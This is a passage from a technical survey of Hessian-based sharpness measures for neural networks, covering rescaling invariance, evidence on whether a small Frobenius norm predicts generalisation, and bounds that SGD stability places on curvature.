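| Normalised sharpness | Every diagonal entry | Whole layers and single units |
| Minimum sharpness | The trace of each layer's block | Whole layers |
| Relative flatness | One layer's block | Whole layers, and the units that the layer feeds |
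| Fisher-scaled sharpness | The Hessian and the Fisher matrix | All of them, in theory |

The simplest correction measures how the loss responds when each weight changes by a given percentage. Cheng and colleagues multiply each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ by the sizes of the corresponding weights, |wᵢ||wⱼ|. Rescaling multiplies a weight by some factor and divides the matching row and column of H by the same factor, so the scaled entry doesn't change. For the ab network, the scaled matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] wherever ab = 1, and its Frobenius norm is 2.

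To adapt the random estimator, we multiply each entry of the probe by the magnitude of the corresponding weight, compute the Hessian-vector product, multiply each entry of the result by the same magnitude, and take the squared length. This requires no extra Hessian-vector products or further approximation. Cheng and colleagues estimate the trace and largest eigenvalue of the scaled matrix, but the same products can also be used to estimate its Frobenius norm.

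However, the scaled measure leaves out any weight that is zero, however strongly the loss depends on it. Cheng and colleagues also warn that a scale-invariant measure can still differ between parameter settings that give the same function. Suppose a network adds two parallel paths, y = (u + t)x, with loss ½(u + t − 1)². The plain Hessian is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] everywhere, so F is always 2. The scaled norm equals u² + t² at every minimum, so it varies even though the function is the same, from 0.5 at u = t = 0.5 to 181 at u = 10 and t = −9.

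### Normalised and minimum sharpness

Tsuzuku and colleagues derive their measures from a PAC-Bayesian bound, an upper limit on the error that a network with random noise in its weights makes on new data. More noise raises the training loss but lets us describe the weights less precisely. For a layer with weights W, a Hessian block with trace T and noise of variance s², they approximate the rise in loss by Ts² and the penalty for precision by ‖W‖²/(2λs²), where λ is a constant. Choosing s² to minimise the sum of these terms makes the sum proportional to √(‖W‖²T). Adding this square root over all layers gives matrix-normalised sharpness.

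Multiplying a layer by α multiplies ‖W‖² by α² and divides T by α², so the measure does not change. Computing it requires only the trace of each layer's block, which the earlier layer-by-layer estimate provides.

Rescaling a single unit still changes ‖W‖²T. Suppose two hidden units feed one output through weights of 1, and the loss has a second derivative of 1 with respect to each weight. Then ‖W‖²T = 2 × 2 = 4. If we multiply one of these weights by 10 and divide the same unit's incoming weights by 10, the function stays the same, but the second derivative for that weight falls to 0.01, so ‖W‖²T becomes 101 × 1.01, or about 102.

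To remove this dependence, Tsuzuku and colleagues let the noise vary by row and column of each weight matrix and find the best noise levels numerically. Computing the resulting measure, normalised sharpness, requires every diagonal entry of the Hessian. They estimate entry i by averaging vᵢ(Hv)ᵢ over random probes v, using finite differences to approximate Hv, and set negative estimates to zero.

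Setting negative estimates to zero biases the result upwards. If a true entry is zero and its estimate has normally distributed errors with standard deviation 0.1, the estimate averages about 0.04 after this step. In a large network, millions of such errors can add up. *Minimum sharpness* (Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi, 2021) calls the diagonal estimate computationally heavy and numerically unstable.

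Their alternative is the smallest trace that rescaling whole layers can produce. If a network has D layers whose blocks have traces T₁, …, T_D, rescaling turns the trace into the sum of the T_d/α_d², where the factors α_d must multiply to 1. By the inequality between ordinary and geometric means, the smallest possible sum is

D × (T₁ × T₂ × … × T_D)^(1/D).

For the ab network, this is 2√(a²b²) = 2. Rescaling individual units can still change the value, as in the example with two hidden units.

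Random probes can estimate the layer traces, but Ibayashi and colleagues compute them exactly. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network's outputs are linear in the weights of any one layer, so the traces can be computed from first derivatives alone. For a convolutional network and 1,000 images, this took 0.33 seconds, compared with 21 seconds when the second derivatives were computed directly. The method needs one backward pass per class plus one more, so it is much more practical for ten classes than for a language model with tens of thousands of possible tokens.

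The same idea works for the Frobenius norm. A random probe that is zero outside layer e gives estimates of ‖H_de‖² for every layer d, so one such probe per layer covers all the blocks. We can then search for the factors that minimise F. With D layers, this takes D times as many Hessian-vector products as the plain estimate. For two layers, the formula given earlier makes the search unnecessary.

### Relative flatness and balanced networks

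Relative flatness, which Petzka and others introduced in 2021, covers only one layer, usually the last one before the output. Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues (2023), in *FAM*, define it as

κ = Σₛ Σₜ (wₛ · wₜ) × trace(Hₛₜ),

where wₛ is the vector of weights into unit s of the next layer, and Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives between the weights into s and the weights into t. Rescaling unit s multiplies wₛ and divides Hₛₜ by the same factor, so κ does not change.

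κ solves only part of the rescaling problem, although Adilova and colleagues say that it solves it. With a single output, κ is ‖w‖² times the trace. In the example with two hidden units, κ rises from 4 to 102.

Computing κ requires the Hessian of the chosen layer, which has 25 million entries if the layer has 5,000 weights. Adilova and colleagues therefore describe a version that takes less computation, ‖w‖² times the trace of the layer's Hessian, for any number of outputs. The Girard–Hutchinson estimator can estimate this trace using probes that are zero in all other layers. Unlike κ, this version is not invariant to rescaling the units that the layer feeds. Neither version measures curvature in the rest of the network.

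Pal and Rai instead rescale every hidden unit until its incoming and outgoing weights have a fixed ratio, then compute the curvature. All networks that differ only by rescaling end up at the same point, so any Hessian-based measure gives them the same value. We could estimate F there with the ordinary method, without corrections. However, the value depends on the ratio. They choose it by how well the resulting Bayesian model explains the training data, but there is no such standard choice for F.

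### Symmetries of attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have symmetries beyond rescaling. In the basic design, an attention layer compares two tokens using the product QKᵀ of two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q by QA and K by K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. For an attention head of width 64, A has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free entries.

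In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that this is why existing sharpness measures fail for transformers. They redefine sharpness on a quotient manifold, a space in which all equivalent parameter settings are one point.

Scaling by parameter size does not solve the problem. If A is a rotation, it also rotates the parameters, which leaves the eigenvalues of H and the plain Frobenius norm unchanged. But the rotation changes the sizes of individual weights, so the scaled norm changes.

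### Curvature measured against the Fisher information

A more general correction compares the curvature of the loss in each direction with how quickly the network's predictions change in that direction. The Fisher matrix G measures this change in predictions. It is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the network's own predictions.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones, H at a minimum becomes (J⁻¹)ᵀHJ⁻¹, and G changes in the same way. These factors cancel in the trace, so it stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that preserves the predictions. The corresponding squared Frobenius norm, the trace of G⁻¹HG⁻¹H, is invariant for the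 same reason.

But G has no inverse in the networks that most need the correction, because G is zero in any direction along which rescaling leaves every prediction unchanged. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* describes the same degeneracy for the symmetries of attention. In the ab network with normally distributed noise of variance 1, G equals H at every minimum, and both have determinant zero. If we leave out the flat direction, the Fisher-scaled sharpness is 1 at every minimum. More generally, in any network where G and H agree, it would depend only on the number of non-zero eigenvalues. Ahmed and colleagues assume that G is positive definite, which excludes these cases.

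In practice they use only the diagonals of the two matrices. They estimate Hᵢᵢ with random probes and Gᵢᵢ from squared gradients, then sum Hᵢᵢ/(Gᵢᵢ + λ) over i, where the small constant λ prevents division by zero. For a Frobenius version, we could divide entry i of the probe by √(Gᵢᵢ + λ), multiply by H, and divide entry i of the result by the same number.

Ahmed and colleagues report that rescaling a network changes this estimate, though much less than it changes the trace. They attribute the change to the diagonal approximation. But plain rescaling changes the diagonal entries of G and H by the same factor, so their exact ratio would stay the same if λ were zero, and it changes only because λ is fixed. In the ab network with λ = 0.01, the estimate falls from 1.98 at a = b = 1 to 1.50 at a = 10. For symmetries that mix parameters, such as those of attention, using only the diagonal does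 not make the estimate invariant, even with λ = 0.

In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the Fisher-scaled value was about 500 times the ordinary trace at all three batch sizes, even though both values varied by a factor of about 180. The scaling therefore added almost no information to the ordinary trace here. They expect this pattern when G is similar in every direction.

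## Does a small Frobenius norm predict good performance on new data?

A small Frobenius norm F often predicts good performance on new data when the networks come from one training recipe and differ only in a setting such as batch size. Across recipes and architectures the correlation is weaker, and weight decay or a different optimiser can reverse it. The experiments that measured F itself date from 2017 to 2022. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured other forms of curvature, so they are only indirect evidence about F.

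### Minima made bad on purpose

Ordinary training rarely ends at a minimum that fits the training data but fails on new data. In 2017, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with initial weights drawn at random from four different distributions. With each distribution, the networks fitted all the training images and averaged between 79% and 85% accuracy on test images. The researchers had to create bad minima in order to study them.

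They did this with an "attack set" of images with wrong labels. Training then minimises

L_train(θ) + γ L_attack(θ),

where γ is the weight given to the wrong labels. A large network can fit both sets. It still classifies the training images correctly, but fitting the wrong labels spoils its predictions on new images. By changing γ and the size of the attack set, Wu and colleagues obtained minima with a wide range of test accuracies.

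The ResNet-32 experiment used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as the training set and the other 40,000 as the attack set. F was small at the minima that did well on test images and larger at those that did badly. V(k), the sum of the logarithms of the k largest eigenvalues, followed the same pattern in small networks trained on 512 images.

However, Wu and colleagues found it almost impossible to rank equally good minima with V(k). This limits the practical value of V(k), because people usually have to choose between several good networks, and they can reject one that guesses at random without computing the Hessian.

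The good and bad networks also differed in what they had learned, since the bad ones had fit thousands of wrong labels. Fitting those labels requires a complicated function, which could separately raise F and lower test accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that F can detect this kind of memorisation, but not that F can tell good networks from bad ones when all were trained only on correct labels.

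In 2021, Zhang, Reid and colleagues used the same method on two-class problems, with 500 training images of handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs of cars and cats. Like Keskar and colleagues, they measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box. Their own approximation relates this measure to the spectral norm, although they call it proportional to the Frobenius norm. Among networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the sharper ones tended to do worse on test images, though with a lot of scatter.

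The correlation between sharpness and test performance broke down in small fully connected networks after a switch to Adam or to Entropy-SGD, a variant of gradient descent designed to find flat regions. Changing the optimiser altered the sharpness but hardly changed test performance. For ResNet-50, switching to Adam weakened the correlation less.

Another predictor, the probability that randomly drawn initial weights would give the same predictions, worked well with every optimiser. This probability is a weighted volume of parameter space, so the result favours volume, for which Wu and colleagues had used F as a substitute.

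### The 2017 bound on complexity

Wu and colleagues' bound on how steeply the output changes with the input, mentioned earlier, is their theoretical reason to expect small curvature at good minima. It applies to a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ φ(bₖ·x + cₖ),

where φ is the activation function, bₖ holds the weights into hidden unit k, cₖ is the unit's bias and aₖ is its output weight. Their measure of complexity, C, is the average squared length of ∇ₓf, the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

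The proof uses the fact that moving the input by a small step d has the same effect on unit k as adding bₖ·d to its bias.

1. Let gₖ be the derivative of f with respect to cₖ. By the chain rule, ∇ₓf = Σₖ gₖbₖ.
2. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives C = Σⱼ Σₖ (bⱼ·bₖ)Gⱼₖ, where Gⱼₖ is the average of gⱼgₖ. The matrix G is the Fisher matrix for the biases.
3. For any two numbers, 2uv ≤ u² + v². Applying this to every term gives 2C ≤ ‖B‖⁴ + ‖G‖², where ‖B‖² is the sum of all the squared weights into the hidden layer.
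4. For half the mean squared error, the Hessian with respect to the biases is the training-set version of G plus a term that contains the prediction errors and φ″. For ReLUs φ″ is zero away from the kink, so the second term disappears. For smooth activation functions it is small if the training error is small.

With enough data, the result is approximately

2C ≤ ‖B‖⁴ + ‖H_c‖²,

where H_c is the block of the Hessian for the hidden biases.

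The bound shows that functions are simple where the Hessian is small. Wu and colleagues conclude the converse, that simple functions lie where the Hessian is small, which does not follow. Take a single unit, f = a × ReLU(bx), with positive inputs, so that C = a²b² and ‖H_c‖ = a². At a = b = 1, both sides of the bound equal 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the function and its complexity are the same, but the right side is about 10,000.

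Using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in step 3 gives the tighter bound C ≤ ‖B‖²‖G‖. In the example, its right side is 1 in both cases because the effects of rescaling cancel. This suggests the norm is more informative when multiplied by the size of the weights than alone.

The theory also covers a different setting from the experiments, which used deep networks and the Hessian for all the parameters. A small C does not by itself guarantee good test results. Wu and colleagues connect simplicity with generalisation using the central limit theorem, which implies that the typical difference between training and test loss is the standard deviation of the per-example loss divided by √N. This holds for a function chosen independently of the N training examples, but training chooses the function to fit them.

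### Changing one setting at a time

Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, tested F on a much larger set of ordinary networks. They trained 2,916 versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with three random seeds for every combination of seven settings. They stopped each run when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01 and discarded runs that never reached it.

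They compared each sharpness measure with the generalisation gap using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if there is no association.

| What varied | Frobenius norm | Trace | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
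| Batch size | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Momentum | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| Learning rate | 0.763 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Weight decay | 0.304 | 0.328 | 0.428 |
| Skip connections on or off | 0.077 | 0.229 | 0.655 |
| Width | 0.004 | 0.158 | −0.762 |
| Batch normalisation on or off | −0.094 | −0.081 | −0.085 |
| All settings together | 0.481 | 0.538 | 0.606 |

(Momentum is the share of each training step carried over into the next, and skip connections let signals bypass some layers.)

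Over all the networks, the Frobenius norm had a correlation of 0.481, which means it put about 74% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. The trace put 77% in the right order, and the largest eigenvalue, with a correlation of 0.415, put 71%. The Frobenius norm did best when only the batch size, momentum or learning rate changed, and it was almost useless for comparing architectures.

Even the 0.992 for batch size is weaker evidence than it looks. Bisla and colleagues tested only three batch sizes and averaged over the seeds, so a high value required only that F and the gap put 32, 128 and 512 in the same order. If larger batches nearly always gave larger gaps, the batch size itself would have predicted the gap just as well.

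The smoothed loss is the average loss after adding normally distributed noise to every weight. For a small noise level σ, the average rise in loss depends only on the trace. Since every run stopped at about the same loss, the smoothed loss and the trace would then rank the runs almost identically. The difference between them must come mostly from noise large enough to make the quadratic approximation inaccurate.

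The smoothed loss ranked networks of different widths in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Bisla and colleagues suggest that a wider network can perform better even at a sharper minimum because it has more capacity. The measure may also contribute to this reversal. If σ is the same for every width, the random step is longer in a wider network because there are more weights to disturb.

### Why weight growth can reverse the correlation

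Cross-entropy loss creates a problem separate from rescaling between layers. With two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the other's. The second derivative of the loss with respect to m is q(1 − q), where q is the probability the network gives to the wrong class. When m is large, both q and the second derivative are close to e^(−m).

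Suppose the margin is a single weight w. Doubling w from 5 to 10 doesn't change the predicted class, but it reduces the curvature from 0.0066 to 0.000045, a factor of about 146.

In deeper networks, larger weights also make the margin more sensitive to each weight, which raises the curvature. But this effect grows only as a power of the weights, while e^(−m) falls exponentially as the margin m grows. For example, if the margin is a × b and both weights grow from 2 to 3, the squared weights increase by a factor of 2.25, but F falls from about 0.12 to 0.002.

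Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing its weights. Weight decay limits this growth, so it should leave the network with more curvature, even though it usually improves performance on new data. Granziol made this argument in 2020 and tested it by training networks with and without weight decay.

| Network and data | Gain in accuracy on new images from weight decay | Norm with weight decay | Norm without |
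|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, handwritten digits | 2.3 points | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 4.2 points | 3 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-100 | more than 5 points | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

PreResNet-164 classified 77.36% of held-out images correctly with weight decay and 73.12% without it. Both versions classified at least 99.8% of the training images correctly, so the difference was almost entirely in generalisation. Weight decay had the same effect on a nine-layer convolutional network, doubling the Frobenius norm of its Hessian while reducing the gap between test and training loss from 1.89 to 1.57.

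The clearest case of a sharper solution doing better on new data is logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. Its loss is convex, so training cannot end in one of several separate valleys. As Granziol increased the weight decay from zero to 0.0005, accuracy on held-out digits rose from 93.48% to 94.08%, and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rose from 12.26 to 15.84. The mean eigenvalue rose by 0.0039, several times more than the curvature of the weight decay penalty could add.

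The values that Granziol calls Frobenius norms probably aren't Frobenius norms. With batch normalisation in evaluation mode, the WideResNet's largest eigenvalue was nearly 1,000 times greater with weight decay than without, but its reported norm was 5 million times greater. The true norm lies between the largest absolute eigenvalue and √p times that value, where p is the number of parameters, here 36.5 million. A ratio of 5 million would therefore require almost all the eigenvalues of the network trained with weight decay to be about equal in size, and the spectrum of a trained network is nothing like that.

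The figures fit squared norms, perhaps divided by p, much better. In that case, the true norms of the two PreResNets would differ by a factor of about 8 instead of 60. The order of the networks would not change, so the reversal holds either way, but its size is uncertain.

Granziol also compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Gadam, which combines Adam, weight decay and averaging of the weights over the last part of training. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, both methods fitted more than 99.6% of the training images, and Gadam did better on held-out images. But the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was almost 40 times greater with Gadam, and its reported Frobenius norm was 0.02, compared with 0.0001 for SGD. The two methods used different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, so the optimiser may not be the only cause of these differences. Even so, the comparison shows that the network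 with the smaller norm can do worse on new data.

The batch-normalisation mode changed the size of these differences but not their direction. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the reported norms in evaluation mode were 0.04 for Gadam and 0.000013 for gradient descent. For the WideResNet, switching from training to evaluation mode raised the ratio of the reported norms from about 400 to 5 million. Granziol prefers evaluation mode because the network makes its predictions in that mode.

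These reversals seem to conflict with the results of Bisla and colleagues, who found a weak positive correlation of 0.304 when only weight decay varied. The results probably differ because Bisla and colleagues stopped every run at about the same loss, while Granziol trained for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data). Without weight decay, a network's loss can fall much lower in the same number of epochs, and its curvature falls along with the loss. Comparing networks at equal training loss removes at least part of this effect.

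### Combining sharpness with complexity

If large scores can hide curvature, measuring their size as well may help. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested whether sharpness predicts generalisation better when paired with a measure of the network's complexity. For each combination of architecture, data set and optimiser, they trained at least 48 networks with different settings and kept those with a training loss of 0.01 or less.

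They used two measures of complexity, the weight norm and the function norm. The weight norm is the length of the parameter vector. The function norm depends only on the network's outputs. It is computed on a fixed set of inputs by subtracting each input's average class score from its class scores, then taking the square root of the sum of the squared results.

The comparison includes only pairs in which one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, which avoids having to choose a formula that combines the two. That network should have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which it has the larger gap, so a rate near 50% means the two measures predict no better than guessing. The table gives the rate for ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, and for pooled networks of four architectures.

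| Sharpness | Complexity | ResNet-18 | Four architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Weight norm | 49.5% | 65.6% |
| Rise in loss under large noise | Weight norm | 3.4% | 29.9% |
| Trace | Function norm | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Rise in loss under large noise | Function norm | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The trace here is of the Hessian scaled by the sizes of the weights. The large noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of half that weight's size.

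The trace was no better than guessing for ResNet-18 and misleading across architectures when paired with the weight norm, but it worked well in both cases when paired with the function norm. This is expected if weight growth is the problem, since low curvature means little unless the scores are also small. However, most of the predictive power may come from the function norm, because replacing the trace with a better sharpness measure made little difference when the function norm was used.

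An earlier study by Jiang and others, which tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks in 2019, was less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues report that two formulas combining sharpness with the weight norm had rank correlations of only 0.360 and 0.398. Leaving out the weight norm hardly changed the correlations. Cheng and colleagues think fixed formulas may lose information that the separate measurements contain.

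When no eigenvalue is negative, the Frobenius norm lies between the largest eigenvalue and the trace. Those two measures usually gave similar results, so the Frobenius norm would probably have behaved much the same, including performing poorly when paired with the weight norm.

The performance of some networks remained hard to predict. For WideResNet without batch normalisation on CIFAR-100, the contradiction rate was between 27% and 32% with every sharpness measure tested, even when using the function norm.

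### The unevenness of the spectrum

Rényi sharpness, the measure of unevenness that Zhang, Sun and Liu proposed in 2025, avoids part of the scale problem. If growing weights shrink every eigenvalue by the same factor, F falls but Rényi sharpness does not change. Rescaling whole layers also leaves it unchanged if it is computed one layer at a time.

Zhang, Sun and Liu tested Rényi sharpness on ResNets and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Within each architecture they varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Rényi sharpness had a stronger rank correlation with the generalisation gap than the trace, the weight norm and several measures based on the rise in loss did. They did not include the Hessian's Frobenius norm in the comparison.

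The comparison favours Rényi sharpness, because several values of α were tried and the one with the highest correlation was reported. Rényi sharpness was also computed separately for each layer, which gave more chances to find a strong correlation. The measures based on a worst-case rise in loss had a similar advantage, since their step size was chosen in the same way, but the trace had no parameter to tune.

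Their rule for choosing α from the spectrum is to set it below 1 if the eigenvalues that matter form widely separated clusters, and above 1 otherwise. The rule agreed with the best-performing α in 1,451 of 1,630 cases (89%). A stronger test would choose α on some networks and measure the correlation on others.

The theoretical argument for Rényi sharpness is less convincing. It starts with an upper limit on test loss that increases with ½ log det H, then replaces the determinant with an expression that is smaller when the eigenvalues are more equal. But for a fixed trace, the determinant is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. For example, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 have determinant 1, while 1.9 and 0.1 have determinant 0.19. The original limit is therefore lower for the uneven spectrum, which has the higher Rényi sharpness. The new limit is only valid if its constant is large enough to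 cover this difference, so the argument gives little reason to prefer an even spectrum.

### Sharp minima from larger data sets

All the comparisons so far used a training set of fixed size, apart from the wrongly labelled images. In 2025, Fan and colleagues compared minima from different amounts of correctly labelled data. A network trained on all 60,000 images of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits reached 97.7% test accuracy, while one trained on only 60 of them reached 67.5%.

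Both networks fit the 60 images, so both are at minima of the loss on those images. Fan and colleagues applied the random-ray method described earlier to this loss, scaling the rays to the size of the weights. Rays from the network trained on 60 images usually went further than rays from the other network, so it was at the flatter minimum despite being much worse on new digits. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where a convolutional network's test accuracy was 75.5% when trained on all the data and 23.0% when trained on a thousandth of it.

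The experiment estimated volume rather than F. Such estimates mostly reflect average curvature, as the earlier analysis of random rays showed, and the mean and minimum distances usually ranked the two minima in the same order as the estimated volume. The result is therefore strong evidence against the general claim that flatter minima perform better, but it does not prove that F would rank the two minima the same way.

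Fan and colleagues started with about 6,000 MNIST images and found that adding wrongly labelled images produced minima with much smaller volumes. Adding correctly labelled images also shrank the volumes, but by less. A network that has to fit more examples usually ends at a sharper minimum of the original loss, whether the labels are right or wrong, but the labels determine whether the extra examples help or harm its predictions.

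When Fan and colleagues changed the batch size instead of the data, flatter minima performed better, as Keskar and colleagues also found. The direction of the correlation therefore depends on how researchers obtain the minima they compare.

Comparing curvature between training sets of different sizes is also risky when each network is measured on its own data. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the greatest distance that Fan and colleagues could move the weights shrank roughly as D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training images. A thousand times as much data reduces this distance by a factor of about 3.6. In a quadratic bowl, that corresponds to about 13 times as much curvature, even though the network trained on more data performs better.

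Sharpness can rise while a single network improves. In modular arithmetic, a small network can fit its training examples early and learn to solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. Fan and colleagues measured the volume over 5,000 epochs of such training and found that it shrank steadily, including during the long period before test accuracy rose. They suggest that the final network uses a simple algorithm for the task, even though its parameters have to be precise.

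### Does low curvature cause good performance?

Sharpness can change without any change in performance. Zhang, Reid and colleagues trained a network on 500 images of digits until it stopped making training errors at epoch 140, then trained it for another 1,000 epochs. Its sharpness kept falling, although it gave every training and test image the same label as before. When they rescaled the weights at epoch 639, the sharpness jumped. After a little more training, the sharpness fell again and the network returned to almost the same predictions.

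Low curvature therefore can't be the direct cause of good predictions. A change in training, such as removing wrong labels from the data, may still lower curvature and improve predictions through separate effects.

Cheng and colleagues warn that the success of training methods that penalise curvature does not settle whether a small F predicts good performance on new data. Weight decay, for example, often improves test accuracy, yet the weight norm it penalises can be a poor predictor of accuracy across a collection of networks. Penalising F could likewise help through other changes it makes during training, even if F were a poor guide to which finished network is best.

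Comparing networks that have the same data, architecture and settings but different random seeds would rule out many of these alternative explanations. Bisla and colleagues trained three seeds for every combination of settings, but they averaged over the seeds before computing the correlations. Their results therefore cannot show whether F predicts which of several otherwise identical runs will perform best on new data.

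## Does training limit the Frobenius norm, and can one train to reduce it?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) cannot settle at a minimum where the Hessian's Frobenius norm F is too large. The limit depends on the learning rate and the batch size. Researchers have also lowered curvature by adding a penalty to the loss. These penalties often improve accuracy, but the experiments do not show that a lower F is the reason.

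### The limit from the learning rate

Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters. With a single parameter, the gradient at distance d from the minimum is hd, where h is the curvature, so each step multiplies d by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks if h is less than 2/η, which is 20 when η = 0.1. If h is larger, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it began.

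With many parameters, the same rule applies along every eigenvector. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) states that, for gradient descent on the full training set, the stable minima are exactly those whose largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η. This limits F only weakly, because if all p eigenvalues were 2/η, F would be 2√p/η, which is 20,000 for a million parameters and η = 0.1.

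Random batches make the limit stricter. Andreyev and Beneventano give an example with two training examples that depend on different parameters. Suppose each example's loss has curvature h in its own direction and none in the other's. The full loss averages the two, so its Hessian has two eigenvalues of h/2. But a step on a single example multiplies the distance from the minimum in that example's direction by 1 − ηh, so h must be at most 2/η to keep the distance from growing. The eigenvalues of the full Hessian can therefore be at most 1/η, half of what full-batch descent allows.

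### The bound on the Frobenius norm

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, derived a limit on F for networks in general. They assume that the loss is half the squared error, that the network has one output, and that it fits all N training examples exactly at the minimum. Every example's gradient is then zero at the minimum, so SGD stays there if it starts there. They therefore study what happens after a small disturbance.

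One analysis treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near a minimum. The minimum is called linearly stable if the average loss in this simplified model never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value.

Let d be the displacement from the minimum and ∇fᵢ the gradient of the output for example i. The error on example i is ∇fᵢ·d, its loss is ½(∇fᵢ·d)², and the gradient of that loss is (∇fᵢ·d)∇fᵢ. Let C be the covariance matrix of these gradients, which describes how much they vary from example to example in each direction. If the size of the error is unrelated to ∇fᵢ, and the average gradient is small compared with the individual ones, then

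C ≈ 2L × (1/N) Σ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ = 2LH.

The noise therefore grows with the loss L, and its variance along each eigenvector is proportional to the curvature there. Real networks satisfy this only roughly, so the bound uses an alignment factor,

μ = trace(CH) / (2LF²),

which equals 1 when the approximation is exact. It is smaller when the noise is weaker or points less towards the sharp directions.

The proof follows the average loss through one step with batch size B.

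1. The step changes d to d − η(Hd + ξ), where ξ is the noise from the random batch. The noise has mean zero and covariance C/B.
2. Since the loss is quadratic, its average after the step is the loss after a step without noise, plus η² trace(CH)/(2B).
3. The loss after a step without noise cannot be negative. Dropping it and substituting the definition of μ shows that the average new loss is at least (η²μF²/B) × L.
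4. If the factor in brackets is greater than 1, the average loss grows exponentially. A stable minimum must therefore satisfy

F ≤ √(B/μ) / η.

If μ varies near the minimum, the bound uses a value that μ never falls below.

With η = 0.1, B = 128 and μ = 1, the limit is about 113. At a minimum with twice that norm, each step would multiply the average loss by at least four, so ten steps would multiply it by at least a million. Doubling the learning rate halves the limit, and quadrupling the batch size doubles it. The effect of batch size fits Keskar and colleagues' finding that large batches led to sharper solutions.

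The squared norm appears because the variance of the noise along eigenvector i and the rise in loss from a given movement along it are both proportional to λᵢ, so their product is proportional to λᵢ². If the noise had the same total variance but no preferred direction, the argument would limit only the trace, to √(pB)/η, which is about 113,000 for a million parameters. The argument also depends on the noise growing with the loss. If the noise stayed bounded and η were below the full-batch limit, the average loss could rise at most linearly with the number of steps.

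### How the bound did in tests

Wu, Wang and Su tested the alignment assumption on four kinds of small model, including a fully connected network and a convolutional one. The alignment factor, μ, stayed well above zero throughout training. When they made the convolutional network more than a hundred times larger, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0.

F also stayed almost constant as the small models grew, while the trace rose considerably. The extra parameters must therefore have added mostly small eigenvalues, which raise the trace but barely affect F.

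The larger tests used VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, with η = 0.1 and B = 64. To match the theory, the researchers removed weight decay, data augmentation, batch normalisation and learning-rate decay, and trained until the loss was below 0.0001. F was again nearly independent of model size. But μ was only about 0.1 for VGG-16 and 0.01 for the ResNets, which gives limits of about 250 and 800. When the networks were trained on only two of the ten classes, μ was about 0.1 for all of them, so the limit may be looser for problems with many classes.

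For VGG-16 and VGG-19, the measured norms were fairly close to the bound. The bound was tighter with smaller batches, as expected from a proof that ignores everything except the noise.

However, the norms may be too high. When the training loss is zero, F² is the average of (∇fᵢ·∇fⱼ)² over all pairs of training examples, including each example paired with itself. The CIFAR-10 estimates use only 50 random images, so pairs of an image with itself, which give the largest values, make up one pair in 50 instead of one in 50,000. This biases F upward, as random batches do. The bias also affects trace(CH), so F looks closer to the limit than it is.

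The researchers tried several sample sizes and judged 50 sufficient. But if μ is 0.1, reaching even half the limit for VGG-16 would require at least 40 eigenvalues of 20, the largest value that η = 0.1 allows. Networks trained on ten classes usually have far fewer large eigenvalues.

The escape experiments do not depend on this estimate. In the small models, the researchers let full-batch gradient descent settle at a minimum and then switched to SGD with the same learning rate. SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they instead reduced the batch size from 64 to 4, which lowers the limit on F by a factor of four. The loss again grew exponentially.

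### Limits on the trace

*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) shows that a different definition of stability limits the trace instead of the Frobenius norm. Wu and Su call the earlier condition "loss stability" because it follows the average loss. Their new condition requires that the average squares and products of the displacement's components not grow. For batches of one example, this gives trace ≤ 2/η.

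The result is easy to check when every ∇fᵢ has the same squared length T, which is then also the trace of H. After one step, the average squared displacement is

|d|² − η(2 − ηT) dᵀHd.

It grows if T is greater than 2/η.

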